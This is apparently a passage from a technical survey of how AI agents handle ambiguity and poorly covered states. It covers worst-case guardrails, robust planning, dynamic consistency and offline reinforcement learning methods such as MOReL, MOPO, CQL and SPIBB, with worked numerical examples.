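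These results support the theory, but each evaluation covered only 15 episodes. An agent that broke the rule in 10% of episodes would get through 15 without a violation about one time in five, so the tests could not confirm the 5% limit used in ordinary Pacman. The assurance that the agent stays within that limit comes from the proof. The simulator also sampled every state equally, so the experiments contained no uncovered states. Collecting 20,000 samples in each of Pacman's 4,624 simplified states would require more than 92 million samples, even for only one action per state, and few real systems could collect that much data.

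### The most worrying plausible theory

Intervals treat each transition separately. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work with whole theories of the world. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data, one of whom is right. A majority vote could overrule the right member. If the committee instead adopts the highest estimate of harm any member gives, that estimate is at least as high as the right member's.

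Members of a real committee would not be equally credible, so the method considers only theories that remain plausible. It ranks the theories by their probability given the data and keeps the n-th theory if

P(n) ≥ α · [P(1) + P(2) + ··· + P(n)].

The guardrail then blocks an action if any remaining theory puts its probability of harm above a threshold. In this invented example, four theories disagree about an action:

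| Theory | Probability | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The average prediction is about 0.05. With α = 0.1, only theories A and B remain, and the worst-case estimate is 0.02. With α = 0.05, theory C also remains, and the estimate rises to 0.30. With α = 0.01, it is 0.90. A worst case over too few theories can therefore be less cautious than a plain average.

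Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate never falls below the true risk of any action. The proof does not need independent data, which matters because an agent's own choices affect what it observes. The true theory must be on the list with a probability above zero, a condition that fails if the agent cannot represent the relevant feature of the world.

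The method was tested on an "exploding bandit", a simulated machine with ten levers that pay random rewards. The machine explodes and ends the episode if a single reward is too high, so the agent's goal conflicts with its safety. There were 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start. Across 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α near 1 rarely intervened, and the machine often exploded. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With values in between, the results were similar to those of a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

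A 95% guarantee in this setting requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At that end of the range, the guardrail blocks nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems, since a simple theory can fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict harm.

The experiment also shows the danger of limiting risk one action at a time. Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, the agent often died when the limit was 10% per action. If each of the 25 actions in an episode carries a 10% risk, the chance of dying is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. The violation budget avoids this because it applies to the whole run.

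In an uncovered state, the outcome depends mostly on the initial probabilities. Suppose two theories agree about everything the agent has observed and differ only about the strange directory. More data on ordinary directories will never change their relative odds. If the alarming theory began half as likely as the other, it stays half as likely, and the guardrail keeps blocking deletion. If it began a millionth as likely, the guardrail may exclude it from the start. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about theories that differ over whether harm happened or was merely recorded. No observation can distinguish between those theories as long as the records are accurate.

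*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) later made the idea part of a larger design, a "Scientist AI" that predicts without pursuing goals of its own and could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. If a scenario has a probability of effectively zero, estimates that depend on it become undefined. The paper suggests that the guardrail reject questions that rely on such estimates, especially where harm could result, so it would fail closed in at least one kind of uncovered state.

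*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) redefines the guardrail to withhold an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. The log-odds of a probability q are ln(q/(1 − q)), so an increase from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 20% to 33%. The prediction approximates an average over theories instead of relying on the single most worrying theory, and the threshold includes a margin for error.

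This kind of comparison can fail in an uncovered state. If the predictor has no information that separates acting from abstaining, it gives both the same probability of harm. The difference is then zero, which is below any positive threshold, so the guardrail allows the action. The design also assumes that abstaining is safe. Bengio and colleagues say that situations where abstaining is also risky need separate analysis, and that an agent needs a conservative default action to fall back on. They leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

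### Softening the worst case

The simplest way to make a robust planner less cautious is to shrink the uncertainty set. Lowering the confidence level from 99% to 90% narrows Hoeffding intervals by about a quarter. But an action with no samples has the interval [0, 1] at any confidence level. Shrinking that interval requires an assumption, such as a list of possible transitions or a claim that the new state resembles known ones.

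Another option is to keep the links between probabilities, which are lost when each probability gets its own interval. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads to a good state with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. An agent that chooses between them with a fair coin reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. But a planner that gives each action its own interval of [0, 1] values the coin toss at zero, because its adversary can make both actions fail. Grand-Clément also discusses "lightning does not strike twice" sets, which limit how many states can depart from their expected probabilities. An adversary with such a limit could not make every uncovered state fatal at once.

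*Percentile criteria* leave out the least favourable models. The agent starts with a probability distribution over models. For each plan, it finds the value that the plan achieves or exceeds in, say, 95% of them, and it chooses the plan for which that value is highest. This prevents far-fetched models from determining the plan, but if an action is fatal in 4% of the models, the criterion can leave those models out too.

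Percentile planning is also NP-hard, as Benyamine and colleagues report. Applying the percentile to each state separately gives the wrong answer. If the qualities of two states are independent, the chance that both are in their worst 10% is only 1%, so a planner that assumes every state is in its worst 10% is far more pessimistic than its designer intended.

Benyamine and colleagues prove a general result behind this difficulty. They consider criteria that depend only on how a plan's value is distributed across models, and that never give a plan a lower score when its value rises. Among these criteria, only the worst case and the best case satisfy a Bellman equation if the unknown probabilities stay fixed during a run. If new probabilities are drawn at every step, the average also satisfies one.

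Their example shows why averaging fails when the probabilities are fixed. An agent earns 1 per step and stays in the game with an unknown probability X, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of ½, the true average value is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, but applying the averaged Bellman equation once to that value gives only about 1.35. The equation doesn't account for the evidence that X is high each time the agent stays in. The worst case avoids this problem because the adversary always sets X to 0, so both calculations give 1. Worst-case planning is therefore popular partly because it is convenient, and its popularity is weak evidence that it is the right way to handle ignorance.

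A planner can get around the result by remembering more than the present state. Bäuerle and Rieder (2019), in *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity*, let the agent's policy depend on everything it has observed so far. They score a plan by

(1/λ) · ln Σ μ(P) · e^(λ·C(P)),

where C(P) is the plan's expected cost under model P, μ(P) is the model's initial probability, and λ measures aversion to ambiguity. This is the exponential form of the smooth rule, applied to a whole run. Suppose a plan costs nothing under 95% of the models and 100 under the rest. Its average cost is 5, but its score is 8.2 at λ = 0.01 and 70 at λ = 0.1. Bäuerle and Rieder prove that, under some technical conditions, the best plan is the one that an ordinary Bayesian would choose with a more pessimistic prior. Like the smooth rule, the method still needs a prior to start from.

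*Regret-based planning* extends minimax regret to whole plans. The agent chooses the plan π that minimises

max over P in U of [ max over π′ of V(π′, P) − V(π, P) ],

where V(π, P) is the value of plan π under model P. This lowers the penalty for models in which every plan does badly, since the agent could not have done better there anyway. It is harder to compute state by state, because the best alternative plan depends on the whole model.

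Minimax regret can favor one of two actions with the same worst case. Suppose one uncovered action is worth anything from −100 to 10 and another is worth anything from −100 to 2. Both have a maxmin value of −100. The largest regret is 102 for the first action and 110 for the second, so an agent minimizing its largest regret takes the first. It prefers that action for its better best case, even though the worst case is just as disastrous. If the agent could also stop, at a value of 0, the largest regret from stopping would be only 10, and the agent would stop under either rule.

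## Do cautious rules stay consistent over a series of decisions?

An agent that assumes the worst can make a plan, carry out the first part without trouble, and then drop the rest. It can also turn down free information. Critics of ambiguity aversion regard both as signs that cautious rules are irrational.

### A plan that the agent abandons

Suppose a delivery robot's route crosses two bridges. A flood has weakened exactly one of them, and the robot can't tell which. The weak bridge has a 20% chance of collapsing under the robot, and the other is safe. After the first bridge, the robot could use a ford instead of the second, with a 10% chance of being lost. It could also avoid both bridges by taking a mountain track, with a 25% chance of being lost.

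| Plan | Risk if first bridge is weak | Risk if second bridge is weak | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bridges | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| First bridge, then ford | 28% | 10% | 28% |
| Mountain track | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A robot that uses the maxmin rule plans to cross both bridges. The first one holds. The second is now either safe or has a 20% chance of collapse, so its worst-case risk is 20%, against 10% for the ford. The robot takes the ford, so it ends up following the plan it ranked last when it set out.

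The robot changes its plan because the worst case has changed. At the start, the worst case for the ford plan was a weak first bridge, because that danger added to the danger of the ford. Once the robot has crossed the first bridge, that danger has passed, and the worst case is a weak second bridge.

A robot with a single prior doesn't have this problem. If it thinks each bridge is equally likely to be the weak one, the ford plan has a risk of 19% at the start and is already its first choice. After the first bridge holds, the chance that the second is weak rises to 5/9, so crossing it has a risk of about 11%. The ford is still better, so the robot follows its plan.

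Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, define *dynamic consistency* as a condition on any two plans that are identical up to the present. If the agent will rank one plan at least as high as the other whatever it learns next, the agent must rank that plan at least as high now. The maxmin robot violates this condition. At the start, it prefers crossing both bridges to the ford plan. But if the first bridge holds, it will prefer the ford plan, and if the bridge collapses, the two plans are equally bad.

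A robot that foresaw its change of mind would know that if it set out for the bridges, it would end up taking the ford, at a worst-case risk of 28%. It would therefore choose the mountain track, at 25%. A robot that could commit to its original plan would face a worst-case risk of only 20%.

Rules that leave the choice open have a similar difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of a case by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which someone offers an agent two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Each has an expected value between −10 and 15, so such a rule allows the agent to refuse each in turn, although accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. Elga argued that no rule for sets of probabilities could forbid refusing both, but later acknowledged in an erratum that one kind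 of rule can. A maxmin agent accepts both bets if it plans ahead, but refuses both if it considers each one alone.

### Evidence that widens the range

Evidence usually narrows a range of probabilities, but it can also widen it, which is called *dilation*. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2011) repeats an example from the statistician Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. The second toss might always match the first, or always differ from it. Before the first toss, the probability that the second lands heads is 1/2. After the agent sees the first toss, whether it landed heads or tails, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

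The disk agent could meet the same problem. Suppose it knows that deletion does harm for exactly 5% of directories of a certain kind. Each directory also carries a tag, A or B, and the agent doesn't know what the tags mean. Before it reads the tag, deleting is worth 4.5 and archiving 4, so it would delete. After it reads the tag, the probability of harm could be anything from 0 to 1, because either tag might mark exactly the directories where deletion does harm. The agent therefore archives in either case.

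Before reading the tag, the agent can estimate that doing so would leave it 0.5 worse off, so it would give up as much as 0.5 to avoid free information. An agent with a single prior would never do this. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, roughly speaking, new information has positive expected value for such an agent.

The philosopher Roger White thinks dilation reveals a faulty theory of belief. He argues that if the agent knows its range will be 0 to 1 whatever it sees, its range should be 0 to 1 already. The usual defence considers each probability distribution in the uncertainty set separately. In some, A probably marks the important directories, and in others B does. When the agent reads the tag, each distribution's probability that the directory is important changes for a good reason, and the distributions in which it rises after A are not the ones in which it would have risen after B.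 This is a fair defence of the widened range as a description of what the agent knows, but it doesn't improve the agent's choice.

Dilation also makes the width of a range an unreliable measure of how much evidence the range is based on. A monitor that flagged states with wide ranges would start flagging these directories as soon as the agent could read their tags.

The reverse problem is a range that never narrows. Suppose a kind of directory is either dangerous, with a 10% chance of harm from each deletion, or safe, with a 1% chance. If the agent starts out allowing any probability from 0 to 1 that the kind is dangerous, and updates each one by Bayes' rule, the range will still be 0 to 1 after a thousand harmless deletions, because some of the starting probabilities were so close to 1 that even this evidence hardly lowers them. The intervals that robust planners build from counts avoid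 the problem because they don't start from a prior.

### Rectangularity

Epstein and Schneider restore consistency by enlarging the uncertainty set. A set is rectangular if the agent can take the probabilities for the next step from one model in the set, take the probabilities for everything afterwards from other models in the set, and always get a model that is also in the set. If E is what the agent learns at the next step, the combined model R gives an outcome s within E the probability

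R(s) = P(E) · Q(s | E),

where P and Q can be any two models in the set.

In the bridge example, one model has a weak first bridge and the other a weak second bridge. A rectangular set must also contain a model in which both are weak, so the worst-case risk of crossing both rises to 1 − 0.8², or 36%. The worst-case risk stays at 28% for the ford plan and 25% for the mountain track. The robot now takes the track from the start and never has a reason to switch plans.

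Epstein and Schneider prove that, under some background conditions, maxmin preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if the set is rectangular and the agent updates each model in it by Bayes' rule. One of the conditions is that every model gives every possible observation a probability above zero. The value of a plan then satisfies

V(now) = min over next-step probabilities of E[ u(now) + β · V(next) ],

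where u is the immediate payoff and β the discount factor. This has the same form as the robust Bellman equation for a fixed policy. In a robust MDP, rectangularity lets the adversary choose separately in each state, which is the same freedom to combine parts of different models. Consistency and fast computation therefore depend on the same property. It allows the agent to work backwards from the end, solving each step without looking at the others.

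The drawback is that the agent guards against combinations of hazards that no single plausible model allows. The flood weakened only one bridge, yet the robot plans as if it had weakened both. If there were ten bridges and one was weak, the risk of crossing them all would be 20% under every plausible model, but the rectangular set would raise the worst case to 89%.

Ellsberg's three-colour urn gives a more extreme result. Suppose the agent will first hear whether the ball is yellow. The smallest rectangular set then allows the probability of red to be anything from 1/9 to 1, although exactly a third of the balls are red. The agent values a bet on "black or yellow" at zero because its worst case combines the model with no yellow balls and the model with no black ones, even though the 60 balls that aren't red must be black or yellow. Epstein and Schneider use a narrower range, from 15 to 45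 black balls, and the agent still stops preferring this bet to "red or yellow". They take the urn as a case in which ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic. They find dynamic consistency more natural where people already describe the uncertainty one step at a time, as with a random walk whose chance of moving up lies in some interval.

Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will learn and in what order. If the agent first learns whether the ball is red, rather than whether it is yellow, the original set for the urn is already rectangular. A designer who wants consistency without needless caution therefore has to know in advance how the evidence will arrive, which is hard for states that nobody foresaw.

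### Is the behaviour irrational?

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue that problems like these count against ambiguity aversion itself. They call a choice rational if the person who made it wouldn't regret it after hearing the decision analysed. They examine the ways an ambiguity-averse agent might handle a conflict between its plan and its later preferences, and find each one embarrassing.

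An agent that doesn't foresee the conflict can lose money for no benefit. Suppose it is offered a free bet that pays 10 if the ball is red or yellow. For a small fee, it can instead have a ticket that pays 10 on yellow and, once it hears that the ball isn't yellow, lets it choose whether to win the 10 on red or on black. It pays the fee, planning to choose black, because "black or yellow" has a known chance of winning. But when it hears that the ball isn't yellow, it prefers red, because red's worst-case chance of winning is now 1/3 and black's is 0. Whatever color the ball is, the agent gets what the free bet would have paid, minus the fee.

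An agent that does foresee the conflict may refuse information, as the disk agent did. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) propose instead updating the uncertainty set in whatever way keeps the original plan optimal. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the agent's choices then depend on money it has already spent. Suppose the agent will bet on red or black after hearing whether the ball is yellow, and can pay a fee beforehand to win 10 on yellow as well. If the fee is 3, it pays and plans to bet on black, which is worth 3.67, compared with 3.33 for betting on red without paying. If the fee is 4, it doesn't pay and plans to bet on red. When it hears that the ball isn't yellow, it faces the same choice in both cases apart from the fee, but it bets on black if it paid and on red if it didn't. To justify betting on black, it has to discard every model with fewer than 15 black balls, though nothing it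 has seen counts against them.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that rectangularity keeps the theory consistent by leaving out ordinary situations, such as being told whether the ball is yellow.

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that a theory of ambiguity can't combine dynamic consistency, an unrestricted range of attitudes to ambiguity, and *consequentialism*, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Epstein and Schneider restrict the attitudes, and Hanany and Klibanoff drop consequentialism. Siniscalchi would drop dynamic consistency and have the agent plan around its own future choices. He agrees with the critics that an agent is irrational if it fails to foresee those choices.

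On Siniscalchi's account, an agent refuses information in order to commit itself to a plan, not because it dislikes information. It knows that what it learns will lead it to abandon the plan it now prefers. If it could bind itself to any plan, information could never hurt, since it could commit to ignoring it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated an argument of this kind. They say that a smoker who throws away cigarettes is guarding against a physical urge, whereas a way of making decisions is the agent's own creation, which the agent can change. Siniscalchi answers that someone who has thought the matter over and kept the same preferences has passed the critics' own test, so the remaining disagreement is a matter of taste.

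Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, separately points out that many of the critics' arguments don't apply to several of the newer models of ambiguity. He also thinks Ellsberg's urns are a poor place to look for reasons sensible people might be averse to ambiguity.

Commitment is easier for software than for people, because a designer can usually make a program store its plan and follow it. Avoiding information is therefore harder to justify in a machine than in a person. But commitment can also look reckless. The committed robot would drive onto a bridge that may have a 20% chance of collapse, even though the ford beside it has a 10% risk.

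### When is the worst case fixed?

Grünwald and Halpern offer a way to decide whether the robot should keep to its plan. They describe the maxmin rule as a game against a bookie who picks a model from the uncertainty set. In the first version of the game, the bookie picks before the agent observes anything, and in the second, the bookie picks afterwards, having seen the same evidence. They prove that the plan made in advance is the best strategy in the first game, and that updating and then choosing is the best strategy in the second. The apparent inconsistency arises when an agent plans for one game and then acts as if it were playing the other. They also explain that an agent may be better off without information in the second game because the bookie receives it too and may benefit more from it.

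The flood is over before the robot sets out, so which bridge is weak is already settled. The robot is therefore in the first game and should cross both bridges. If a saboteur were watching the robot and could weaken whichever bridge came next, the robot would be in the second game, and the 36% risk would be realistic. The disk agent is also in the first game, because reading a tag doesn't change what the tags mean. Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring an observation is optimal if, for every probability of harm in the set, the set includes a model in which the observation is irrelevant. The agent should therefore delete the directory regardless of the tag.

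If the set is rectangular, updating is also optimal in the first game, so the agent doesn't need to know which game it is in. This makes a rectangular set more attractive in an uncovered state than the bridge example suggests. The robot's original plan is good only if the flood spared one bridge. If the flood damaged both, the plan's 20% limit is wrong, but the rectangular set's 36% limit still holds. Some of the extra caution therefore protects the agent if its list of plausible models is wrong.

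### Between the worst case and the average

Rectangularity makes the worst case consistent, but not milder attitudes. As described earlier, Benyamine and colleagues prove that only the worst and best cases satisfy a Bellman equation when the unknown probabilities stay fixed. Their theorem already assumes a form of rectangularity, because it covers only problems in which the unknown probabilities in different states are independent. It also assumes that the possible values form a convex set, meaning one without gaps. If a continuity condition replaces the requirement that a plan's score never falls when its value rises, only the average satisfies a Bellman equation, and only if new probabilities are drawn at every step.

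The proof shows that the alternatives fail because they break arithmetic conditions that a Bellman equation imposes on a criterion. Doubling every value must double the score, but it doesn't under the exponential form of the smooth rule. The score for the sum of two independent amounts must also equal the sum of their scores, which is not true of percentiles. For example, if two independent amounts are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the 5th percentile of each is 0.05, but the 5th percentile of their sum is about 0.32, not 0.10.

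Hurwicz's rule, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases, passes both tests but fails a third, which involves multiplying probabilities. Suppose a robot has to reach a depot and then complete a job there, and the probability of each step could be anything from 0 to 1. The overall chance of success also lies between 0 and 1, so a robot that weights the two extremes equally values the whole plan at 0.5. If it works backwards instead, it first values being at the depot at 0.5. The plan is then worth between 0 and 0.5, depending on the chance of getting there, so the robot values it at 0.25. A rule that uses only the worst case gives 0 by either method, and one that uses only the best case gives 1.

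If a designer replaces the minimum in a robust planner's Bellman equation with a less pessimistic rule, the planner therefore won't necessarily optimise that rule over the whole plan. Benyamine and colleagues suggest several alternatives. The planner can store extra information along with the present state, much as Bäuerle and Rieder's method stores the history. It can search directly for a good policy without a Bellman equation, though the best policy may then depend on more than the present state. Or the designer can have it apply the softer rule afresh at every step and accept the result. This last option is consistent by construction, but its scores are harder to interpret. The 0.25 in the depot example, for instance, is no longer the midpoint between the best and worst possible outcomes.

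### Keeping account of what did not happen

*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning and decision designed to keep worst-case reasoning consistent without enlarging the set. It is for agents whose models can't include a complete description of the world, for instance because the world contains the agent. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains its update rule. Each model has a weight and an offset. When the agent observes something, the weight shrinks in proportion to how improbable the observation was under the model. The offset grows by the model's expected value from the outcomes the observation ruled out.

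The bridge example is easiest to follow if we count losses. After the first bridge holds, the model in which that bridge was weak has a weight of 0.8 and an offset of 0.2, which accounts for the collapse that could have happened but didn't. The other model has a weight of 1 and an offset of 0.

| Next step | First bridge was weak | Second bridge is weak | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second bridge | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.20 | 0 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 | 0.20 |
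| Ford | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 | 0 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 0.28 |

These are the figures from the original table, so the robot keeps to its plan. The full rule also rescales the weights and offsets, but this doesn't change the ranking. In Siniscalchi's terms, the method gives up consequentialism, because the choice after the first bridge depends on a collapse that can no longer happen. The critics' complaint about Hanany and Klibanoff also applies, because the update depends on what the agent values as well as on what it has seen.

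Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind. In an environment with unknown probabilities, it had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents. The implementation handles only problems without states, in which the agent repeatedly faces the same kind of choice, so it cannot yet plan a route like the robot's.

Related work studies how quickly an agent can learn which uncertainty set it faces. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), the learner doesn't initially know the true set, and its regret is how far its reward falls short of the worst-case value that set guarantees. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) considers models that cover only one recommended action in each state. Such a model gives a lower bound on the average of the reward plus some function of the next state if the agent takes that action, and no prediction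 for other actions.

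## How do agents trained on fixed data treat what the data lack?

Many agents have to learn a policy from a fixed record of what someone else did, such as hospital charts or logs of human driving, without trying any actions themselves. This is called *offline reinforcement learning*. The record never contains every action in every state, so the learner needs a way to handle what is missing. The usual approach is *pessimism*, which means valuing poorly known actions at or near the low end of what the data allow. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes pessimism's dominance to the assumption that the learned policy is final, so the agent cannot correct its mistakes later.

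### Why missing actions look good

Many learners estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. For each recorded move from s to s′ with reward r, the learner updates its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

The maximum covers every action in s′, including those that nobody took. The data can't correct the values of those actions, so they depend on the program's starting values or a neural network's extrapolation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that if one of these values happens to be high, the maximum selects it. The error then spreads to the values of earlier states. An offline learner can't correct it the way an agent that could act would, by trying the overrated action, getting a poor result and lowering its estimate.

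Actions that appear only once or twice in the data cause similar trouble. Suppose one action is worth 0.5 and appears 400 times, while twenty others are worth 0 and appear once each. Every reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate among the twenty will then be about 1.9 on average, and a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a worthless one more than 99% of the time. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this *spurious correlation*, because the same noise affects both the learner's choice and the errors in its estimates.

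### Ending the run: MOReL

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) handles missing data by changing the model in which the agent plans. It first learns transition probabilities P̂ from the fixed data, then labels a state-action pair "known" if it can guarantee that P̂ is within a distance α of the true probabilities. In practice, it trains four neural networks and labels a pair unknown if any two disagree by more than a threshold, so it has the weaknesses of ensembles described earlier.

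The planning model also contains an extra state called HALT:

- if (s, a) is known, the next state follows P̂ as usual;
- if (s, a) is unknown, the next state is HALT with certainty;
- the agent can never leave HALT, and receives −κ there at every step.

Entering HALT is therefore worth −κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 1 and γ = 0.95, this value is −20, which is as bad as the worst possible run if ordinary rewards lie between −1 and 1.

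Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in this model can't exceed its true value by more than a small modelling error. They also limit how much the agent can lose because of missing data. With R as the largest reward and T as the time when the best policy would first enter unknown territory, the loss is at most

(2R / (1 − γ)) · E[γ^T].

With the same numbers, this bound on the loss is about 0.24 if the best policy stays in known states for 100 steps, and about 24 if it leaves them after ten. The largest possible loss in this setting is 40, so the guarantee is very weak when the policy stays in known states for only ten steps. No offline method can do much better in the worst case.

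In the MOReL experiments on simulated walking robots, planning without HALT worked fairly well at first, but performance often fell after a few hundred rounds as the planner exploited errors in the model. MOReL, which uses HALT, improved steadily. Its results still depended on the training data. A four-legged robot scored about 3,660 after learning from a partly trained policy's runs, but only about 1,000 after learning from random runs.

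### Subtracting a penalty: MOPO and conservative Q-learning

MOPO lets the agent enter unknown territory for a price. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace each reward with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the price. The agent can take a few uncertain steps and return, whereas in MOReL one such step ends the run. If u is never below the true error and λ is large enough, a plan's penalised value is at most its true value. In practice, u is the largest standard deviation that any model in an ensemble predicts, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this choice has no theoretical guarantee.

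MOPO's flexibility helped when it had to learn a jumping policy from records of a simulated cheetah running. It scored about 4,017, compared with 2,971 without the penalty and 1,809 for the best recorded run. On a dataset that combined a one-legged robot's expert and weaker runs, however, MOPO scored 24, compared with 56 for the same kind of planner without a penalty and 112 for simple imitation of the recorded runs.

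Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, works without a model of transitions. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train Q to minimise

α · [average Q under μ − average Q under π_β] + ½ · (error in the usual update)²,

where μ gives the new policy's action probabilities and π_β gives each action's share of the record. If Q is a simple table, the minimum works out as

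Q(s, a) = usual update − α · [μ(a | s) / π_β(a | s) − 1].

Training lowers an action's estimated value if the new policy takes it more often than the recorded data do, and raises it if the new policy takes it less often. Kumar and colleagues prove that if this adjustment is weighted heavily enough, the learner doesn't overestimate its policy's value. The proof assumes that every action appears in each recorded state. If an action is missing, the formula for the adjustment divides by zero, and training lowers the action's estimated value without limit.

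The penalty in this formula depends on an action's share of the record, not on how many times the action appears, so like the single-number estimates described earlier, it doesn't reflect how much evidence there is. CQL also penalises actions only in states that the record contains. Kumar and colleagues point out that the policy may reach other states once it is in use, and its values there are unpenalised extrapolations.

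### Copying the old policy: SPIBB

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, keep the policy that produced the record, which they call the baseline π_b, as the default. If N(s, a) is the number of times that action a appears in state s, the new policy follows the rule

π(a | s) = π_b(a | s) whenever N(s, a) < N∧.

The designer chooses the threshold N∧. All the remaining probability goes to the well-tested action with the highest estimated value. The method, SPIBB, therefore changes the old policy only where the data justify a change.

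Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse overall than the old one. However, a useful guarantee on a grid with 25 states and four actions requires a threshold in the millions, while the experiments used thresholds such as 10 and 20.

Those experiments repeated the learning 100,000 times on a small grid where the old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Ordinary learning improved the average score but sometimes produced disastrous policies. A robust MDP planner stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and ignored the goal. A method that penalised rarely tried actions did very well on average with a penalty coefficient of 0.003, but it acted like ordinary learning at 0.002 and like the robust planner at 0.004. SPIBB was safe in nearly all settings, even in the worst 1% of runs. But in other tests, where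 the old policy was poor, it was too cautious when data were scarce.

### The same state under each design

Suppose a delivery robot has to learn from 1,000 recorded trips down a corridor. In four of them, the old policy steered into a loading bay. The robot earns its whole reward at the end of the trip.

| State and action | Times in record | Estimated value | Old policy's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
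| Corridor: go straight on | 996 | 5 | 99.6% |
| Corridor: turn into the bay | 4 | 12 | 0.4% |
| Bay: follow the wall | 3 | 6 | 70% |
| Bay: cut across | 1 | 12 | 20% |
| Bay: reverse | 0 | None | 10% |

Turning into the bay has a value of 12 only because one robot once cut across it successfully, so a naive learner would turn into it on every trip.

With a threshold of ten tries, **MOReL** treats the turn as unknown and goes straight on. If the robot still ends up in the bay, say because someone pushes it there, every action leads to HALT in the planning model, so all three tie, as they would for a robust planner. The real robot doesn't stop, because HALT exists only in that model. It does whatever its training happened to leave in place, which may resemble the old policy if the designer started training by imitating that policy.

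Suppose a MOPO-style penalty is c/√n for an action tried n times. With c = 10, cutting across the bay is worth 2 and following the wall about 0.2, so the robot cuts across based on a single trip. With c = 20, the values are −8 and about −5.5, so it follows the wall. The choice switches at a c of about 14, and the record gives no basis for choosing a c above or below that. CQL has a similar switch. If the new policy always cut across, CQL would subtract 3α from the value of cutting across and add α to the value of following the wall, so cutting across would no longer have the highest value once α exceeded 1.5.

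**SPIBB**, with the same threshold of ten, copies the old policy in the bay. The robot follows the wall 70% of the time, cuts across 20% of the time and reverses 10% of the time, although nobody has recorded what happens when a robot reverses there. In the corridor, it still turns into the bay on 0.4% of trips. Laroche and colleagues offer a variant that can make thinly recorded actions rarer but never more common. The variant changes nothing in the bay, because lowering one action's probability there would mean raising another's, which the variant forbids.

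### The case for pessimism

Jin, Yang and Wang analysed a general method called *pessimistic value iteration*. It works backwards from the end of the task and subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a) from each estimate before choosing an action. The penalty has to be large enough that, with high probability, every estimate is within Γ of the right value. The learned policy then falls short of the best one, π*, by at most

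2 · Σ E under π* of [Γ(s_h, a_h)],

where the sum covers the steps h of the task.

This bound depends only on the states and actions that the best policy visits. In the earlier example with 21 actions, a penalty of 3/√n covers all the errors at once with about 94% probability. When it does, the agent's shortfall is at most 0.3, because the good action appears 400 times and so has a penalty of 0.15. The other twenty actions, each tried once, fall 0.5 short, so the agent must have chosen the good one, however lucky the others' results were.

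This guarantee is useful only if the data cover a good policy. If the good action appeared once and the worthless ones 400 times each, the good action's penalty would be 3 and the bound on the agent's shortfall would be 6, which guarantees nothing. The agent would probably choose a well-tested worthless action. Jin, Yang and Wang prove that if coverage of the best policy's path grows in proportion to the number of recorded runs, the shortfall shrinks with the square root of that number, so four times as many runs halve it. They also prove that no method can have a much better worst-case guarantee for a class of problems called linear MDPs.

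According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a pessimistic learner can do about as well as any policy that the data cover well. Guarantees without pessimism had required data that cover all policies, which is much harder to achieve in practice. *A Tutorial* (2025) gives the example of driving logs, which cover little beyond what human drivers do. An agent could learn to drive about as well as the good drivers in such logs, but the guarantee does not extend to an emergency manoeuvre that none of them made.

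### When pessimism gets in the way

The theory concerns the worst case, and recent work has asked how much pessimism costs in ordinary ones. An early sign came from *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which found that CQL did worse on two tasks as random actions made up more of the record. (A larger random share also leaves a smaller expert share, so pessimism may not be the whole explanation.)

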